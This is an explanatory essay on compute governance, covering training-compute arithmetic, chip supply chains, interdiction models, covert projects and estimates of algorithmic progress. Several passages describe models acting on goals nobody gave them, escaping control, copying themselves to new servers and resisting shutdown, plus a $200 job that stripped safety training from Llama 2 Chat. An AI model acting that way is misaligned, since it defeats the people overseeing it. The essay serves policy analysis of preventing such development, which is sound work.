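# Preventing Dangerous AI Development at Least Cost as Chips and Algorithms Improve

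## Why computing power is the usual place to intervene

Developers of artificial intelligence (AI) build their most capable systems by running thousands of specialised computer chips for weeks or months. These systems write software, answer questions and help with research. Some researchers and officials fear that a later generation could help someone make a biological weapon, break into computer networks on a large scale, or act on goals that nobody gave it. The gravest outcome they discuss is human extinction. A government that shared this fear would want to prevent anyone, including a hostile state working in secret, from building such a system. It would also want to spend as little money, give up as few benefits and intrude on as few lives as possible. The right measures would change over the years because chips get cheaper and programmers find ways to do the same work with fewer of them.

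Most plans for preventing dangerous AI development start with chips. Researchers call computing power "compute". Compute governance means using access to chips, or knowledge of who holds them, to influence which AI systems people build. Governments already practise it. In October 2022 the United States banned sales to Chinese organisations of the chips most relevant to AI.

### What goes into a model

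Current AI models are neural networks. A neural network consists of a very long list of numbers, called weights, and a program that uses them to turn an input, such as a question, into an output, such as an answer. The weights come from a production process rather than being set by hand. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) lists three technical inputs to that process: data, algorithms and compute.

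Data is the text, images or other material the network learns from. Algorithms are the mathematics and code that determine the network's design and how it learns. Compute is the chips that carry out the calculations, mostly descendants of the graphics processing units (GPUs) that engineers first designed for video games. People supply all three, so Sastry and colleagues treat talent as a secondary input, though it is sometimes decisive. For example, the inventors of the Transformer, the network design behind today's language models, used about as much data and compute as others already had.

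Chips also need a lot of electricity. The H100, a data-centre chip from the American company Nvidia, is a common yardstick for AI hardware. Sastry and colleagues calculate that a cluster of 20,000 H100s would draw more than 25 megawatts, not counting networking, storage and cooling.

The inputs can substitute for one another to some extent. A better algorithm achieves the same capability with less compute, and more compute can make up for a mediocre algorithm. Compute gained its special place because of a regularity that researchers call scaling laws. For a given algorithm, the network's error on its training task falls smoothly and predictably as compute, data and the size of the network grow together. Developers could therefore improve their models by buying more chips, and they did. The regularity holds for the average error, for instance in predicting the next word of a text. It can be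 used much less reliably to predict when a model will acquire a particular skill, which is what a government worried about weapons would most like to know.

### Training a model and running it

During training, the chips work through the data in small portions, compare the network's output with the right answer, and adjust the weights slightly to reduce the error. After very many adjustments, the developer has a finished model. Running that model is called inference, during which the weights stay fixed and the chips only calculate outputs.

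Training a frontier model takes far more hardware than running a copy of it. Barnett (2026) writes in *The Closing Window* that training a frontier model, meaning one of the most capable of its day, may take 10,000 or 100,000 GPUs, but a single cluster of a few GPUs can then run it. (Running models still uses most of the industry's compute, because millions of people use them at once.) Fine-tuning, which modifies a finished model through a short extra round of training, typically takes less than 1% of the compute of the main training run, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026). Sastry and colleagues cite a team that spent $200 and used one GPU to strip the safety training out of Llama 2 Chat, a model whose weights Meta had made public.

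The gap explains why plans for prevention concentrate on training. Once a model exists, its weights are a file that thieves can copy. Barnett notes that the weights of the largest openly available models come to about one terabyte, which fits on an ordinary external drive. A government that had deleted every copy would have no good way to prove it to a rival. Sastry and colleagues add that a single use can be enough to do the harm, because once a model has produced a design for a new pathogen, the design can spread without the model. Training is also easier for a regulator to find, since it takes place in a very large building, while a model in use may be running on a few chips among millions.

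That contrast is becoming less clear because "reasoning" models give better answers when they run for longer, so part of their capability now comes from inference. Barnett replies that reaching a dangerous level of capability may still require a large cluster if it takes a lot of inference.

### How to calculate training compute

The unit of compute is the floating-point operation, or FLOP: one piece of arithmetic, such as adding or multiplying two numbers. Training compute is the total number of these operations that went into a model, and it is the product of four quantities:

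*training compute = number of chips × speed of each chip × share of that speed in use × time*

Speed here is a rate, measured in FLOP per second, while training compute is a total number of FLOP. The third quantity, usually called utilisation, accounts for chips running well below their advertised speed because they spend much of their time waiting for data from memory or from other chips.

Sastry and colleagues give an example using an outside estimate that GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, required about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP. An H100 chip performs up to 990 trillion operations per second in a number format common in AI work. At 30% utilisation, it delivers about 3 × 10¹⁴ useful operations per second. At that rate, one chip would need roughly 67 billion seconds, or 18.7 million hours, to do the computation for GPT-4. At their estimated rental price of $5.60 an hour, this would cost about $100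 million.

The same total computation can be done with many chips quickly or with fewer chips over a longer time. The run takes 78 days with 10,000 H100s, a little over two years with 1,000, and 21 years with 100. Someone with few chips can compensate by training for longer, but only up to a point, which can be calculated from the formula. An inspector who knows how many chips a company owns and how fast they are can also use the formula to calculate the most training it could have done in a year. If the company owns a mix of chips, the inspector can convert them into H100-equivalents (H100e), the number of H100s that would have the same total speed.

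The formula leaves out number format and memory. Chips run faster on less precise numbers, so an accurate count has to state the format. In the June 2023 interview *Lennart Heim on the compute governance era* (Wiblin and Harris, 2023), Heim, a computer engineer then at the Centre for the Governance of AI, pointed out that the GPUs of the day held 40 to 80 gigabytes, while large models took up half a terabyte or more. Such a model has to be spread over many chips, even if one chip could do the calculations given enough years.

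### Four properties of compute

The case for intervening at the chips, as Sastry and colleagues make it, rests on four properties, which they call detectability, excludability, quantifiability and supply chain concentration. They rate each input to a model on all four, and they rate the finished model as well:

| Property | Compute | Data | Algorithms | People | Finished model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
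| Detectability | High | Low | Low | Medium | Low |
| Excludability | High | Medium | Low | Medium | Medium |
| Quantifiability | High | Medium | Medium | Low | Low |
| Supply chain concentration | High | Low | Medium | Medium | High |

These ratings are judgements rather than measurements, and several of the nineteen co-authors worked at OpenAI. Heim, Anderljung and colleagues raise this themselves in a shorter summary, *Computing Power and the Governance of AI*, and call suspicion of bias healthy. Still, the ratings for compute follow from fairly plain facts about hardware.

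Large clusters are hard to overlook, whereas algorithms and data can fit on a laptop. Clusters need permits and a heavy grid connection, may cost billions of dollars, and stand in industrial buildings that can cover several football fields. A state could still put a data centre underground or inside another industrial site, though Sastry and colleagues knew of no AI supercomputer hidden this way when they wrote. Satellite pictures also do not show whether the chips in a data centre are training a model, serving customers or forecasting the weather.

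Computing power is excludable, meaning that someone can keep others from using it. Two people cannot use the same chip at full speed at the same time, and whoever holds the chip can unplug it or end the rental. No one can withdraw a published method this way, because removing a paper from the web does not affect copies that researchers have already downloaded. In the 1970s, the United States government tried and failed to restrict access to RSA, an encryption algorithm.

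Chips are also easy to count, and their speed is known. Data can be measured in gigabytes, but a model learns more from a gigabyte of Wikipedia than from a gigabyte of forum posts, and there is no agreed scale for the difference. Algorithms are even harder to measure, and Heim remarked that it is hard even to say how much better one is than another. Measures of human talent such as citation counts are crude, and civil liberties rightly limit how far a state may track or direct what people think about.

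The fourth property is a concentrated supply chain. One company in Taiwan, TSMC, makes the large majority of the most advanced AI chips, using machines that only ASML, a Dutch company, can supply. A government with influence over a few firms in a few countries therefore has influence over nearly the whole supply. Heim called excludability and quantifiability "fundamental features" of compute, and the concentrated supply chain a "state of affairs". Physics guarantees the first two, but the supply chain could change.

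Rules on compute can also limit disruption by covering only data-centre AI chips, which leaves phones, laptops, cars and ordinary business computing alone. Sastry and colleagues estimate that in 2022 these chips made up less than 1% of high-end chips and about one in 400,000 of all chips. Comparable rules on algorithms or data would extend to universities, publishers and private computers.

The weakest part of the argument is the assumption that dangerous models need large amounts of compute. AlphaFold 2, a specialised system that predicts the shapes of proteins, outperformed every human expert after training on fewer than 10²³ operations, about a two-hundredth of the estimated number for GPT-4. A specialised model of that size could conceivably be dangerous, and a rule strict enough to cover it would also cover many harmless models. Sastry and colleagues accept this and conclude that compute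 governance suits risks from a small number of very compute-intensive general models.

### A period that may end

Even for those models, a control that is cheap today will cover less tomorrow, because the compute needed to reach any fixed capability falls each year. Heim and Pilz, in *What Increasing Compute Efficiency Means for the Proliferation of Dangerous Capabilities*, give a small example. Training a program to classify a standard set of photographs with 93% accuracy cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021, because both hardware and software improved. If something similar happens to a dangerous capability, a rule that once applied to a handful of giant data centres will have to cover smaller and smaller collections of chips to keep preventing it. Small collections are more numerous and easier to hide, and most of their owners are harmless, so enforcement costs more and intrudes on more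 people. The alternative is to leave the rule unchanged and let it cover less. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* calls this problem the most widely discussed structural threat to the approach.

Heim raised this worry early, in a 2023 interview. He said that compute governance works because AI needs a lot of compute, and that if a new algorithm let everybody train GPT-4 on a smartphone, he would have a hard time governing it. The host, Robert Wiblin, asked when a person with $100,000 could train a model as good as GPT-4. Heim roughly estimated seven or eight years, which would mean 2030 or 2031, then gave reasons to expect a longer wait: good ideas may get harder to find, companies had begun to keep their methods secret, and memory was improving more slowly than speed. Wiblin thought these obstacles would add a few years at most, and estimated that the whole period in which governments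 could restrict access this way would last five or ten years. The phrase "only a temporary phase" comes from the summary Wiblin and Harris wrote for the episode; Heim said more mildly that compute governance "buys us a couple of more years".

Heim also had a counter-argument, on which the field is divided. The same improvements that let a small group train an older model cheaply also let the richest developers get more out of their giant clusters. The best models therefore stay expensive, and governments can still use chips to regulate the few companies that build them. How much this helps depends on what makes a model dangerous. If a model is dangerous only when it is more capable than the models that police forces and security teams have, old capabilities can become cheap without much harm as long as the defenders stay ahead. This was roughly Heim's hope. But if a model becomes dangerous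 at some fixed level of capability, for example because it can guide a novice through making a pathogen, better models elsewhere help only if someone can turn them into a working defence.

Barnett, writing in August 2026, considers the compute needed to reach a fixed level of capability. He expects compute governance to become infeasible at some point if algorithms keep improving, for example once a single consumer GPU can train a catastrophically dangerous model. He also doubts that anyone would recognise the point of no return when they reached it, because researchers understand AI development too poorly to predict how much compute such a model would need.

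## Defining the actor, the danger level and the costs

Nobody can say which measures would prevent dangerous AI most cheaply without first deciding whom to stop, from building what, and for how long. A government that has made those decisions can write its problem as a minimisation:

*choose the set of measures with the lowest total cost, provided that the chance of the actor reaching the danger level before year T stays below p*

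The danger level is the capability that the government wants to prevent the actor from gaining. T is the end of the period, say 2035, and p is the highest chance the government will accept that the actor will reach that level by T, say 5%. The date matters because the compute needed for a fixed capability keeps falling, so measures that keep the chance below 5% until 2030 may not do so until 2040. A government that fears several actors needs the cheapest set of measures that keeps each of them within the limit.

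The condition refers to a chance because nobody, including the people running such a project, knows in advance how long it will take. *Interdiction Games on Markovian PERT Networks*, a mathematical paper on delaying a weapons project, therefore treats the length of each task as random. It also considers a defender who acts while the project is under way.

### A builder who changes plans

The actor in this problem is a determined one: it will spend heavily, hide its work and switch to another method if the first one fails. Operations research, the mathematics of planning, has a way to include this behaviour. Brown, Carlyle and colleagues (2009), in *Interdicting a Nuclear-Weapons Project*, modelled a contest between a country that wants a bomb as soon as possible and a defender who wants to delay it. The defender moves first and picks tasks to obstruct, within a limited budget. The builder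 sees which tasks these are, then chooses a method of enriching uranium and pays to speed up other tasks. The defender looks for the obstruction that makes the builder's best reply as slow as possible:

*longest delay = maximum over the defender's choices of (minimum over the builder's replies of the finishing time)*

The case study describes an imaginary country with about 200 tasks to complete and three enrichment methods to choose from. Without interference, the country finishes in 260 weeks. If the defender obstructs the two best tasks to target and the country never notices, it finishes in 356 weeks. If the country notices and adjusts everything it can, it still needs 348 weeks, so adapting saves only eight. Adapting helps so little mainly because all three methods require cascade loading, a task that is part of getting the linked enrichment machines into operation.

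Brown and colleagues also assume that the defender learns which method the builder has chosen in time to obstruct the right tasks. A defender without that intelligence would do worse. The costs are fictitious and the delay from each obstruction is an input, so the calculated delays are not estimates for any real country. The model's structure is still useful and gives some results that a planner might miss. In a small example, obstructing any task on the critical path (the chain of tasks that sets the finishing date) delays the builder by two weeks, while obstructing a longer task off that path delays it by four.

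The same reasoning applies to two routes to a large AI model. Suppose a builder needs a cluster of chips and then six months to train the model on it. The builder can smuggle in modern chips, which takes 24 months, or link up older chips that it can buy legally, which costs more and takes 30 months. The defender can add 36 months to either route, or sabotage the training to add 24 months to it. All the numbers are invented.

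| What the defender obstructs | Cost to the defender | Builder finishes after | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | $0 | 30 months | 0 |
| Smuggling | $500 million | 36 months | 6 months |
| Older chips | $700 million | 30 months | 0 |
| Smuggling and older chips | $1.2 billion | 66 months | 36 months |
| Training | $900 million | 54 months | 24 months |

Obstructing only the cheaper route delays that route by 36 months but the project by only six, because the builder switches to older chips. Obstructing only the older chips doesn't delay the project at all. Doing both delays it by 36 months. A planner therefore can't rank measures individually by delay per dollar, because the value of each depends on which other routes are open.

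Sabotage is the cheapest option in the table for a government that needs two years of delay, but it can start a war, so the government has to weigh that risk as well as the money.

Training is AI's closest equivalent to cascade loading, because almost every way of getting a new model requires it. The exception is stealing a finished model, which a plan that deals only with chips would not prevent.

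### Four actors

The cheapest measures depend on who the builder is. Four cases cover most of the range, though the budgets below are working assumptions.

The size of a covert project in a signatory state depends on how many chips inspectors have failed to locate. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) reports that the research organisation Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the company that owns them. Of the rest, Epoch attributes 1.12 million to China, and 3.36 million belong to a mix of smaller companies and unknown owners. An agreement would presumably reduce the number of chips with unknown owners. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, has proposed a US–China regime that would track 98.5% of chips, according to the summary *AI Futures Project Releases Plan A* (2026). The untracked 1.5% of today's stock would be about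 300,000 chips.

A covert project might also be able to power a cluster of about that size. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) estimates that 100,000 H100s draw about 130 megawatts, and the reactors on some aircraft carriers generate up to the low hundreds of megawatts. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) estimates that Colossus, the largest AI cluster in March 2025, cost its owner xAI $7 billion in hardware and drew 300 megawatts. At the same hardware cost per megawatt, 100,000 H100s would cost about $30,000 each, or $3 billion in total, which many states could afford.

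A state outside any agreement has no inspectors to deceive and can spend tens of billions of dollars, but it will have difficulty getting chips if the producing countries refuse to sell. China, which faces American export controls, gives an idea of how many chips such a state could smuggle. Epoch AI's *Chip smuggling* estimates that smugglers had brought 660,000 H100e into China by the end of 2025, with a 90% range from 290,000 to 1.6 million.

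Recent Chinese models seem to have needed far fewer chips than that. Unemployment Labs, a nonprofit research group, searched the published weights of six models for traces of the hardware that generated their starting values, and found a match with Nvidia's Blackwell chips, the generation after the H100. Barik reports in *Did China use export-banned Nvidia chips to train its most advanced AI* that the group estimates five training runs together took about 12,000 of these chips, with a plausible range of 7,000 to 22,000. Financial Express' *Nvidia's export-restricted chips, China's AI rise* puts the cost of some of the clusters at $200 million to $300 million. These figures cover only the final training runs and depend on assumptions about how long and how efficiently the chips ran. The traces also can't show whether the chips were in China.

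Companies have more chips than any other kind of actor and would find it hardest to hide them. Google holds about 5 million H100e, a quarter of the world total, and five American companies together hold over 70%, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer*. Laws are also easy to enforce against a company, because it has offices, bank accounts and a board of directors in some government's jurisdiction.

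The fourth actor is a small group, such as a sect, a criminal gang or a few engineers who disagree with the law. With $10 million, it could buy about 330 H100s at the price above. It could not train a frontier model today, but it could modify or run one that someone else has trained.

| Actor | Hardware budget | Chips within reach | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covert project in a signatory state | About $3 billion | 100,000 H100e, perhaps 300,000 | Discovery |
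| State outside any agreement | Tens of billions | 300,000 to 1.6 million H100e | Supply from abroad |
| Company | $7 billion for one cluster in 2025, more since | Up to 5 million H100e | The law |
| Small group | $10 million | About 330 H100e | Money |

### Which models count as dangerous

Barnett argues that the danger level should be set below models that can cause a catastrophe themselves, for instance by designing a pathogen or escaping human control. A weaker model that can automate AI research may produce a catastrophic successor, so a rule that permits the weaker model may only postpone the problem. He also includes models that someone could modify into either kind. Modifying a model is cheap, so the actors to consider again include small groups.

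Automated research could also weaken the measures. A government can try to slow the spread of efficient training methods by restricting human researchers, but this helps much less once software can do their work. The compute needed to reach the danger level would then fall faster, and the chips used for the research would be running a model rather than training one.

In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues find empirical support for rapid progress towards fully automated AI research, but consider it less clear how much this would speed up AI capabilities or create severe risks. If they are right to doubt this, setting the danger level where Barnett does would forbid some very useful models for little gain in safety. Any danger level also has to allow ordinary assistance with AI research. Models already write a lot of software, including software for AI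 research, so a ban on everything that assists the field would cover products in daily use.

The danger level could reasonably be set at a model that can do most AI research without human researchers, or that someone could cheaply turn into one that can. On Barnett's account, such a model comes before one that could directly cause a catastrophe, so measures that stop an actor from reaching the first should also stop it from reaching the second. Specialised models, such as one for designing pathogens, would need separate rules.

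The danger level is harder to measure than to choose because, as Barnett points out, benchmarks often miss important capabilities. In practice, a government would have to regulate something it can measure, such as training compute, and leave a margin for error.

### Stopping the training or containing the model

The minimisation sets a limit on the chance that an actor obtains a dangerous model. If a government instead allowed the model and tried to control its use, the cost would be far higher, because a model that took 10,000 or more chips to train can run on a few.

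The 20.2 million chips would make at most 2,020 clusters of 10,000, and inspectors could plausibly visit them all. If eight chips are enough to run the finished model, the same stock would make over 2.5 million clusters, each of which would need some kind of monitoring. A covert project with 100,000 chips could then run 12,500 copies of the model at once.

Deleting the model would not restore the situation that existed before it was trained. Barnett explains that ordinary training leaves many copies behind, because developers spread the weights over many chips and save intermediate versions. Even a tamper-proof log could not prove that no copies remain, since someone may have extracted the weights by measuring physical signals from the hardware. The developer is well placed to do this because the machines are in its own building. Rival states would therefore have to monitor the developer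 indefinitely, and the weights might have left before the monitoring began.

The options get worse after a public release. If the model could also copy itself to new servers and resist being shut down, governments might end up considering measures such as shutting down the global internet and setting off electromagnetic pulses at high altitude, which Barnett cites from a RAND Corporation study. He thinks even these might fail, partly because some data centres are shielded.

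Barnett, Scher and Abecassis (2025) conclude in *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* that regulating dangerous AI after deployment would need much more invasive measures and may not be possible at all. All three work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which favours an international halt, but readers who don't share their view of the risk can still accept this conclusion because it follows from the number of chips involved. It holds only as long as models take much less compute to run than to train.

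### Four costs and who pays them

Public spending is the easiest cost to count. It pays for inspectors, customs officers, satellites, intelligence work and any compensation to chip owners. Taxpayers bear this cost, mainly in the countries that do the enforcing.

The forgone benefits are the medicines, scientific results, cheaper services and profits that people would have had from the prohibited models. Investors and AI companies would see their losses and could lobby, but patients who miss a treatment that nobody has invented would not know it, and many of them would live in countries with no say in the decision. How much people lose depends heavily on whether existing models may keep running. Barnett's preferred regime allows this, but if states don't trust one another's monitoring, they may have to switch the chips off, which would also end the benefits of current AI.

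Researchers and chip owners would be the first to lose privacy and freedom. Barnett and colleagues list measures such as tracking where key researchers are and whom they work for, and monitoring their computers. If the compute requirement becomes very low, the measures also include limiting sales of gaming hardware, which would extend the burden to the general public. Barnett and colleagues accept that their proposals would significantly expand international authority over AI development. Those powers could also remain after they are no longer needed, or be used for other purposes.

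A conflict could cause very large losses, including among soldiers and civilians in countries that have no part in the dispute. Barnett thinks a ban might, in extreme cases, need military force. Brown and colleagues considered only mild, non-military obstructions in their case study because they assumed the defender would want to avoid giving cause for war. A planner can likewise exclude certain measures outright, or multiply the chance of war by the damage it would do and add the result to the other costs.

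Adding the costs together requires a common unit, and there is no neutral way to convert a researcher's privacy into dollars. The planner can still list the four costs separately for each set of measures and discard any set that does worse than another on all four, but choosing among the remaining sets is a political decision.

### A fixed limit or a balance of costs and harm

The limit p also needs a justification. Some would drop it and minimise a single sum:

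*total cost of the measures + chance of the actor reaching the danger level × average harm if it does*

Suppose one set of measures costs $500 billion and leaves a 1% chance of dangerous AI development, and a stricter set costs $1 trillion and leaves a 0.5% chance. A government that will accept no more than 0.5% has to choose the stricter set. If it instead weighs costs against harm, it should spend the extra $500 billion only if the average harm from such development exceeds $100 trillion, roughly a year of world economic output.

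Any fixed limit implies a dollar value for the harm, even if nobody states it. In this calculation, choosing a limit of 0.5% over one of 1% means valuing the harm at $100 trillion or more.

Weighing the costs of prevention against the harm prevented works well when people can estimate the harm, such as the damage from a large cyberattack. For extinction, the result depends heavily on whether we count only people alive now or all future generations as well. Including future generations makes the estimated harm so large that it would justify almost any expense or intrusion for a tiny reduction in risk.

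A fixed limit avoids that argument and gives officials a target they can plan for. But if chips and algorithms improve enough, there may be no set of measures that keeps a small group's chance below 5%, and then the minimisation has no solution. Solving the problem for several values of p, and publishing the cost of each reduction in p, would at least let people see what they are choosing.

### The case that prevention costs more than it saves

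Some people would reject every set of measures because of the forgone benefits. Grace (2022), in *Let's think about slowing down AI*, lists their reasons in order to argue against them. Advanced AI might bring long and healthy lives, so a delay that matters little to future generations could mean death for people alive today. It might also protect humanity from other existential threats, in which case stopping it would raise the total risk. And if prevention only works for a while, the world could make the whole sacrifice and still face the same catastrophe a few years later.

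About 60 million people die every year. If the prohibited models would have prevented one death in ten, successfully preventing their development for 30 years would result in 180 million more deaths. Extinction would kill about 8 billion people now alive. Counting only deaths, and giving no weight to future generations, prevention is worth it if it lowers the chance of extinction by more than 180 million divided by 8 billion, or about 2.3 percentage points. Someone who puts the risk at 10% and expects prevention to halve it should therefore be in favour, while someone who puts the risk at 1% should be against, even if prevention works perfectly.

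The figure of one death in ten is a guess, and the estimated loss is proportional to it. The estimate also assumes that the life-saving research needs models above the danger level. If models below that level could do most of that research, much of the loss would disappear. Opponents of prevention can answer that a model able to automate research is the kind that would produce new medicine quickly.

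Grace answers the claim that delay is futile by arguing that people tend to treat anything less than permanent prevention as worthless, when a few years of delay or a partly effective rule may still be worth something. She adds that societies often hold back valuable technologies out of caution. One of her examples also shows that caution can do harm. From the 1970s to the 2000s, American regulators banned human trials of vaccines against strep A, a bacterium that by her figures killed 500,000 people a year worldwide.

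Fist and colleagues take a position in between, and most of their proposals concern preparation. They are not certain that the benefits of slowing AI development outweigh the downsides, especially if governments regulate badly. They would support a measure now only if it targets activities that could cause serious and irreversible harm, does little to slow the spread of existing AI, and costs little or brings clear benefits even if the feared risks never materialise. It should also not put more careful companies and countries at a disadvantage, or create a regulator that someone is likely to misuse. They think research into ways of verifying an agreement passes these tests. A worldwide inspection system would be much less likely to pass them.

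## Estimating how fast the compute needed falls

If the training compute needed for a fixed capability falls modestly faster each year, the effect over the life of a prevention plan is very large. Suppose a model needs 10²⁶ FLOP to train today. If the requirement falls by 3x a year, to a third of the previous year's level, the same capability will need about 4 × 10²³ FLOP in five years, which 500 H100s at 30% utilisation could supply in about a month. If the requirement falls by 10x a year, it will be 10²¹ FLOP in five years, which a single H100 at the same utilisation could supply in under six weeks.

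The evidence doesn't settle which of these is closer to the truth. In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, Anson Ho reviews the published estimates and finds error margins from 1.1x to 300x a year. But much of the spread has identifiable causes, and a planner who knows them can choose a suitable rate for each actor.

### Fitting a trend to finished models

Researchers call the yearly fall in the compute needed "algorithmic progress", though better data causes part of it. To measure it, they need the training compute, release date and capability of many models. Companies often keep the compute secret. Capability is hard to track over time because new models usually master a benchmark, a standard set of test questions, within a year or two.

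The simplest method is to pick a capability level, find each model that reached it with less compute than any before, and draw a line through those models. The slope of the line is the rate of progress. The result can be absurd when there are few models. GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4, performed about as well and used about a fifth of the compute. Epoch AI points out that, taken literally, this pair implies that the compute needed falls by a factor of 5¹², or about 240 million, in a year.

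The alternative is to fit a scaling law with a term that changes over time:

*capability = k × log(training compute) + b*

Here k is the capability that a developer gains from extra compute, and b is the quality of the algorithms and data available at the time. If b rises by Δb in a year, a developer can reach last year's capability with less compute, and rearranging the equation shows how much less:

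*yearly fall in compute = exp(Δb ÷ k)*

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) used this method in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*. They first built a capability scale covering many years by combining 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. They assumed that a score depends on the gap between the model's capability and the benchmark's difficulty, with a score of 50% where the two are equal. They then found the capability and difficulty values that best fitted all the scores. On this scale, the original GPT-4 has an estimated capability of 1.60 and GPT-5 has 2.65.

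Compute and algorithms improved over the same years, so a fit to all the models can't easily separate their effects. To estimate k, Ho and colleagues instead compared models within each of three generations of Meta's Llama, since the models in a generation share the same algorithms and data but differ in compute. The average k was 0.168, so ten times as much compute adds about 0.39 to capability. With k fixed, they calculated b for the most capable models of each period and found that it rose by 0.297 a year. The compute needed to reach a given capability therefore falls by a factor of exp(0.297 ÷ 0.168), or about 6, each year.

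That figure changes a lot with the choice of Llama generation:

| Models used to estimate k | k | Yearly fall in compute | 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA | 0.18 | 5x | 2–10x |
| LLaMA 2 | 0.20 | 4x | 1–10x |
| LLaMA 3.1 | 0.12 | 20x | 7–50x |

The whole range therefore runs from 1x, which would mean no progress, to 50x. Only twelve models, four from each generation, determine k. Ho and colleagues are suspicious of the LLaMA 3.1 result but found no strong reason to leave it out.

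By their estimate, if the size of training runs were frozen, better algorithms and data would still add about 0.3 to capability each year. The best models gained about 0.55 a year while compute was growing, so capability would keep rising at more than half its recent pace. This assumes that improvements help equally at every scale of compute, which other experiments call into question.

### Estimates for the leading developers

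The most quoted figure is 3x a year, from Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues' *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (2024). They studied language models from 2012 to 2023 and considered only pre-training, the long first phase in which a model learns to predict text. The 95% range, recalculated with newer data, is 1.5x to 64x. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* lists this result alongside a guess of about 4x by Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives a range of 2x to 6x, also from a 2024 study. Image recognition progressed at a similar rate in earlier years: Epoch AI's *Direct Approach Interactive Model* uses a historical rate of 0.4 orders of magnitude, or 2.5x, a year.

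The 2024 study's equation assumes that all developers have equally good algorithms and data at any given moment, a weakness Ho now acknowledges. Researcher Parker Whitfill objected that this could bias the result in either direction, and that the true growth rate might be up to nine times slower.

Later estimates tend to be higher, partly because they include some of the gains from post-training, when developers teach a pre-trained model to follow instructions and reason at length. Ho cites an estimate that the first reasoning models gained as much on certain science and mathematics tests as they would have from 10x more compute. Capability also seems to have risen faster recently. Ho and colleagues find that the capability of the best models rose almost twice as fast after April 2024 as before, although their method often finds accelerations in simulated data that has none.

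Ho's best guess, counting post-training, is that the compute needed falls 10x a year, with an 80% range from 2x to 50x. He admits that his guess might change from day to day. He gives a good reason to doubt that this rate could last. GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3 came out almost six years apart, so 10x a year would make the later model about a million times more efficient, yet the two designs don't look that different.

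### Why followers progress faster

A developer who wants to match an existing model has an easier job than the one who built it. The follower knows that the goal is achievable and may know roughly how the leader achieved it. The follower can also train on the outputs of the leader's model, a technique called distillation that can save a great deal of compute. Ho describes an early case, DistilBERT, which kept 97% of the capability of an older model called BERT and took 3% of the compute to train. That saving of more than 30x excludes the compute used to train BERT, which had to exist before DistilBERT could be made.

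*Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), by Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), measures how fast followers catch up. Scher chose capability levels from 5 to 60 on an index that averages ten benchmarks, and for each level he drew a line through the models that reached it with record-low compute. The median slope is a 16x fall in compute per year. An average that gives more weight to the levels Scher considered most informative is nearly 60x. After considering other evidence, he expects about 20x for the coming year, with an 80% range from 2x to 200x.

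The results for individual levels are erratic, ranging from 2x a year at level 50 to 30,000x at level 45, and each line is based on two to eight models. In the discussion of *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, one critic argued that Llama 3.1 405B and Grok 3 were distorting the result, because their developers had made up for inefficient methods with huge amounts of compute. Scher removed both models and still got 16x for the median and 44x for the weighted average, and the critic withdrew that claim. The critic still considered the method unreliable, but agreed that 3x was too low for followers. Despite disagreeing about the method, the two made similar forecasts when asked how much less compute a developer would need a year later to match a particular DeepSeek model. The critic expected 12.7x less and Scher 20x.

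The line for level 20 is the most useful one for planning over several years because it covers 28 months and probably starts with the first model to pass that level, GPT-4, which scored 21.5 in March 2023. From then until July 2025, the compute needed fell by a factor of 8.6 a year. Most of the steeper lines cover less than a year. Catching up may be fastest just after a new capability appears, when the leader's model is still inefficient and followers have a new source of training data.

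A follower with a tenth of the leader's compute reaches the same capability about nine months later if the compute needed falls 20x a year, and 25 months later if it falls 3x a year. DeepSeek, a Chinese company that publishes the weights of its models, came close to OpenAI's o1 within months and with less training compute. Ho thinks this is less mysterious if the compute needed falls several-fold a year, especially if DeepSeek made heavy use of distillation. A small group can download a model at the danger level once someone releases its weights, so the delay before that release may matter more for the group than any training cost.

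Distillation helps a developer catch up with a more capable model, but not surpass it. As long as no one has built a model at the danger level, a covert project has none to distil, so Scher's high rates don't apply to it. They start to apply once even one company or country builds such a model and others can get its answers.

### What each estimate counts

Scher also differs from Ho and colleagues over which models to include. Ho and colleagues leave out distilled models because they want to know how capability depends on the compute in the final training run. Scher keeps them because followers will use any help they can get. Developers often don't reveal whether they used distillation to train a model, so distilled models are hard to exclude.

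The choice of benchmark also affects the estimate. Scher's index includes many recent tasks, such as using software tools, that hardly anyone trained models for two years earlier, so older models do badly on it and progress looks faster. Developers may also train newer models specifically to do well on such tests. Ho and colleagues' scale has the same problem, though pooling 38 benchmarks makes it less sensitive to any one of them.

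Reasoning models complicate the accounting further because Scher counts the capability they gain from post-training and long answers, but usually only the compute used in pre-training. He compares two models that the Chinese company Alibaba released about seven and a half months apart. The later one, Qwen3-30B-A3B, outperformed Qwen2.5-72B with roughly a tenth of the training compute, but it cost more to run because it wrote much longer answers. Scher thinks this makes little difference to the danger, since a single dangerous task would still cost very little. He also cites Gundlach and colleagues, who found that algorithms lower the price of running models by about 3x a year, and takes this as weak evidence for a lower rate.

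Better data may account for most of the progress. Millidge (2025) argues this in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress*, although he thinks new algorithms contribute more than they did a few years ago. In the most direct test, *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, Patel and Han (2026) took one public training recipe and one public collection of text for each year from 2019 to 2025 and trained small models on combinations of them. With up to 10¹⁹ FLOP per model, the newest text cut the compute needed by 12x compared with the oldest, and the newest recipe cut it by 3.7x. Together they cut it by 1.57x a year, or about 15x over the six years.

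| Estimate | What it covers | Yearly fall in compute | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues | Pre-training, 2012–2023 | 3x | 1.5–64x |
| Ho and colleagues | Most capable models, without distilled ones | 6x | 1–50x |
| Epoch AI | One expert's guess, with post-training | 10x | 2–50x |
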